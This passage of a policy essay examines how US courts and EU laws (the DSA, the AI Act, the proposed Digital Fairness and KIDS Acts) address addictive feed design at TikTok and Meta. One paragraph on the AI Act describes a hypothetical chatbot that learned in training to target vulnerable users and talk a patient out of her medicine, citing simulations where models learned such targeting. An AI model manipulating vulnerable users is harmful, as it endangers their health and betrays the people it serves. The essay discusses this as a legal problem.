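The Los Angeles jury accepted that design can influence a person strongly enough to harm her, which is causal influence, the weakest of the four senses of control. The internal documents suggest feedback steering as well, but a plaintiff can prove negligence without showing that a company measured and adjusted anything, because a speed filter, for example, would be just as dangerous if nobody had tested it.

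Claims about deception and failure to warn come closer to addressing manipulation, because they concern what a company kept from its users. They don't go as far as Frischmann and Selinger would like, since a company could warn people clearly and keep the same design.

No one had to prove domination in any of these cases. The settlement reduces domination a little, because Meta must now answer to an auditor, a court and 51 attorneys general for some of its design choices. Users get no new right to sue if Meta breaks the agreement. Meta denies wrongdoing, and the agreement sets no legal standard for other states.

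The focus on minors makes these cases easier to win, but it also limits what we can conclude from them about adults. The law already assumes that children are less able to judge risks and to consent, so a court can protect them without deciding whether a feed controls adults. Yet Allcott and colleagues measured overuse only in adults. When an Instagram user turns 18, she loses the daily limit, the night block and the compulsory pauses, but the ranked feed can stay the same.

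## How does the European Union regulate manipulative and addictive design?

European Union law gives adults as well as teenagers some protection from the design of a feed. The main law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties fall on very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Instagram, TikTok and X. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those duties.

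### What the Digital Services Act requires

| Article | Who has to comply | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms, except small companies | Not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free and informed decisions |
| 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | Explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use, and why some count more than others |
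| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess "systemic risks" from their services at least once a year, and reduce them |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user |

Article 25 is broadly worded, but it excludes practices already covered by older EU laws on unfair commercial practices and data protection. Those laws will usually cover a shop's fake countdown timer or a cookie banner that makes accepting easier than refusing. The Commission has still enforced Article 25. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the platform's paid blue tick misled users about whether X had checked who ran an account.

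Article 27 requires platforms to disclose much less about their ranking than X has published. A platform can comply without giving any weights, and the explanation goes into the terms of service, which hardly anyone reads. Article 38 gives users a real alternative, such as a chronological feed, but a platform doesn't have to make it the default. Gauthier and colleagues also found that users who switch keep following the accounts that the ranked feed led them to.

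Articles 34 and 35 go furthest, because they make a platform responsible for the effects of its design. The risks it must assess include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and the law's preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate "behavioural addictions". Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026), argue that regulators should also count lost autonomy as a harm. Regulators could then act against a design that keeps many people online longer than they intended without having to prove clinical addiction, which would avoid much of the dispute over the word "addiction".

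### Why the AI Act misses most feeds

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under certain conditions. The technique must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Material distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. A separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation also requires material distortion and significant harm.

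Most feeds probably fail at least one of these conditions. Ranking posts by predicted reactions isn't clearly subliminal or deceptive, especially if the platform explains that it does so. Few courts would call it significant harm when someone scrolls for 20 minutes longer than she meant to. A teenager's severe depression is obviously harmful, but it is hard to show that the ranking impaired a particular decision and that the decision led to the depression. The conditions are better suited to a single serious deception than to a small influence repeated across millions of people.

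A chatbot could meet these conditions more easily. If a commercial chatbot learned to target vulnerable users, as the models in Williams and Carroll's simulations did, and talked a patient out of taking her medicine, both the distortion and the harm would be fairly clear. Its developer could still argue that nobody had chosen the tactic "purposefully", because the model had learned it in training.

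### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has instead relied on the DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks. On 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, and on 10 July it announced a similar one about Instagram and Facebook. Both cases concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission says the companies didn't properly assess the risks of these features and didn't do enough to reduce them. It doesn't say that the law bans the features themselves.

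In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also says that TikTok's time-management tools are easy to dismiss and that its parental controls demand time and skill from parents. The Commission makes nearly the same complaints about Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), including about tools that Meta switches on by default for teenagers.

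In both cases the Commission says that constant new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode". That is a stronger claim than the experiments on interface features support. But Articles 34 and 35 concern risks, so the Commission, unlike the plaintiff in Los Angeles, doesn't have to prove that infinite scroll has harmed a particular person.

The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". It asked TikTok for similar changes, including breaks during the night. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless" picture of the platform and promised to challenge them. Meta has the right to inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing.

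Both findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue, roughly the minimum it has agreed to pay American states over ten years. In the case against X, the Commission reached a decision about 17 months after its preliminary findings. At that pace, TikTok would get a decision in July 2027 and Meta in December 2027, and either company could then challenge the decision in court.

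### A challenge to the ranking itself

On 6 November the Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about "rabbit holes" in its For You feed. A user who watches a few videos about sadness or dieting gets more of them, and the Commission thinks long runs of such videos can damage mental health. Officials told Martin that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking (*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, 2026).

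The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so the case would be about repetition rather than what TikTok should remove. One official said they didn't need the exact algorithm. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want rather than on signals such as how long they watch.

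TikTok had already accepted in its 2025 risk report that repeated viewing of some permitted videos can harm well-being. The report describes "dispersion" software meant to break up runs of similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the report doesn't say how much repetition TikTok tolerates. To support its claim that only a medium risk remains, TikTok cites the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so those figures can't show whether it works, and the Commission says it doesn't.

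TikTok may have better internal evidence. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him, but it suggests that TikTok could compare users with and without its safeguards. Its risk report lacks that kind of evidence.

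### Could the companies have known?

Julian Morgan thinks the case against Meta may fail in court (*Press-Release Governance*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). European law allows a penalty only if the rule was clear enough for a company to foresee what it had to do. The DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention autoplay, and a duty to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is much less specific than an instruction to "turn autoplay off by default". The Commission could have published guidelines on addictive design first, as it did for the protection of minors, but it chose to begin with individual cases.

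Morgan suspects the Commission is really opening a negotiation where Meta might offer changes to avoid years of uncertainty. This is plausible, since the Commission has already accepted commitments from Meta in a separate case about tools for reporting illegal content.

His objection is strong against the specific remedies but weaker against the finding that the companies assessed their risks badly. The law requires companies to assess risks to mental well-being, and its preamble mentions behavioural addictions, so a company could foresee that it shouldn't ignore its own data on children's use at night. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, is much more enthusiastic about the Commission's cases, but she too wants clear, binding rules on design.

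### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The Commission proposed such rules in the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Unlike Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, it would also cover smaller services such as dating apps. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law came into force.

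Article 10 would ban any trader's online interface that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to Article 25 of the DSA, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would cover what that article excludes. A blacklist would also prohibit ten dark patterns in all circumstances, so regulators wouldn't have to prove in each case that the design was unfair. They include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people change their minds. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

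Article 29 would forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the Act's digital rules. For example, if the law required an off switch, a company presumably couldn't hide it behind several menus. Breaking any of these rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. The Commission itself could investigate the most widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

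Article 17 deals with addictive features. It recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (rewards for using an app every day) and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Companies could keep these features but would mostly have to let users turn them off. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This matters because consumer law has traditionally concerned purchases, and someone scrolling through a free feed may not buy anything.

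The proposed EU KIDS Act, from September 2026, would go further by stopping platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that this rule came directly from the TikTok investigation. The Digital Fairness Act leaves age checks to the KIDS Act.

### Who should have to turn it off?

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist but thinks the law still expects people to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choices tedious and people then blamed the law. She also worries that a company could defend a manipulative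 design by pointing to the off switch.

The evidence on defaults supports her main point. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that autoplay raises viewing from 2.0 to 2.3 episodes a night, and that one viewer in ten, otherwise typical, changes any given setting. Offering an off switch would then lower the average only to 2.27, while turning autoplay off by default would lower it to 2.03. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in to such features, but consultation respondents aren't a representative sample.

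The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with its case against Meta, in which it wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default. The difference could be justified because the DSA's risk duties apply only to very large platforms, whereas the new law would also cover a small language-learning app whose users like their streaks. But the Commission criticised Meta and TikTok for relying on tools that users have to manage, so it would be odd to make such tools the main remedy for everyone else.

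Consumer-law scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to update the blacklist, but want it to cover offline practices too. They also welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable, not just their age or a disability. But the wording may be narrower, because it refers to misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. An app could easily detect that someone is still scrolling at midnight, but being tired and lonely might not be grave enough to qualify.

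Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies argued during the consultation that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are partly right. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, though she says such designs have spread anyway because regulators must make a complicated legal assessment each time. That is a good reason for a blacklist, but it doesn't answer the companies' complaint about overlapping laws, and she thinks the proposal's relationship with the DSA needs clarifying.

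### Bans, switches and objectives

These laws and cases pursue three different aims.

| Aim | Examples | Effect on control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a technique | The blacklist; Article 5 of the AI Act | Prevents some manipulation | Companies can look for techniques that the law doesn't cover |
| Give users a switch | Article 38 of the DSA; Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act | Makes a design easier to escape | Most people keep the default |
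| Change what the system optimises | The TikTok rabbit-hole case; the KIDS Act | Changes the target of feedback steering | Outsiders can't easily check it, and somebody has to choose the new target |

If control means manipulation, a ban is the natural remedy, and the blacklist is a good remedy for tricks such as false notifications. But the argument that digital design is control depends mostly on operators measuring behaviour and keeping whatever serves their own goals. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, likewise trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement. A company that loses one technique still has the same reason to find another, and a user who turns off autoplay still gets a feed tuned to keep her watching. The argument therefore calls mainly for changing what companies optimise their systems for.

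How much this achieves depends on the details. Suppose a girl has told a video app that she wants football and not dieting. The app predicts a 0.9 chance that she will watch a dieting video to the end and a 0.5 chance for a football video. It scores each video as

(1 − w) × chance of watching + w × stated interest

where stated interest is 1 for football and 0 for dieting. If w is 0.01, the dieting video scores 0.891 and the football video 0.505, so her stated wishes change nothing. Football comes first only if w is above about 0.29. A rule against relying "solely" on engagement could allow the lower weight unless regulators also check what the feed shows.

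Explicit wishes aren't a perfect target either. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for dieting videos, and in Milli and colleagues' study, users said they preferred opinions they already held. The Commission may be willing to overrule some of children's wishes, but doing the same to adults would replace the company's idea of what they should watch with the regulator's.

A new optimisation target also wouldn't end domination if the company could change it again whenever it liked. The duty to assess and reduce risks helps, because a platform has to justify its design to the Commission every year. But this accountability is rather distant from the people who use the feed, who can state their interests and change their settings but have no vote on what the system should optimise for everyone.
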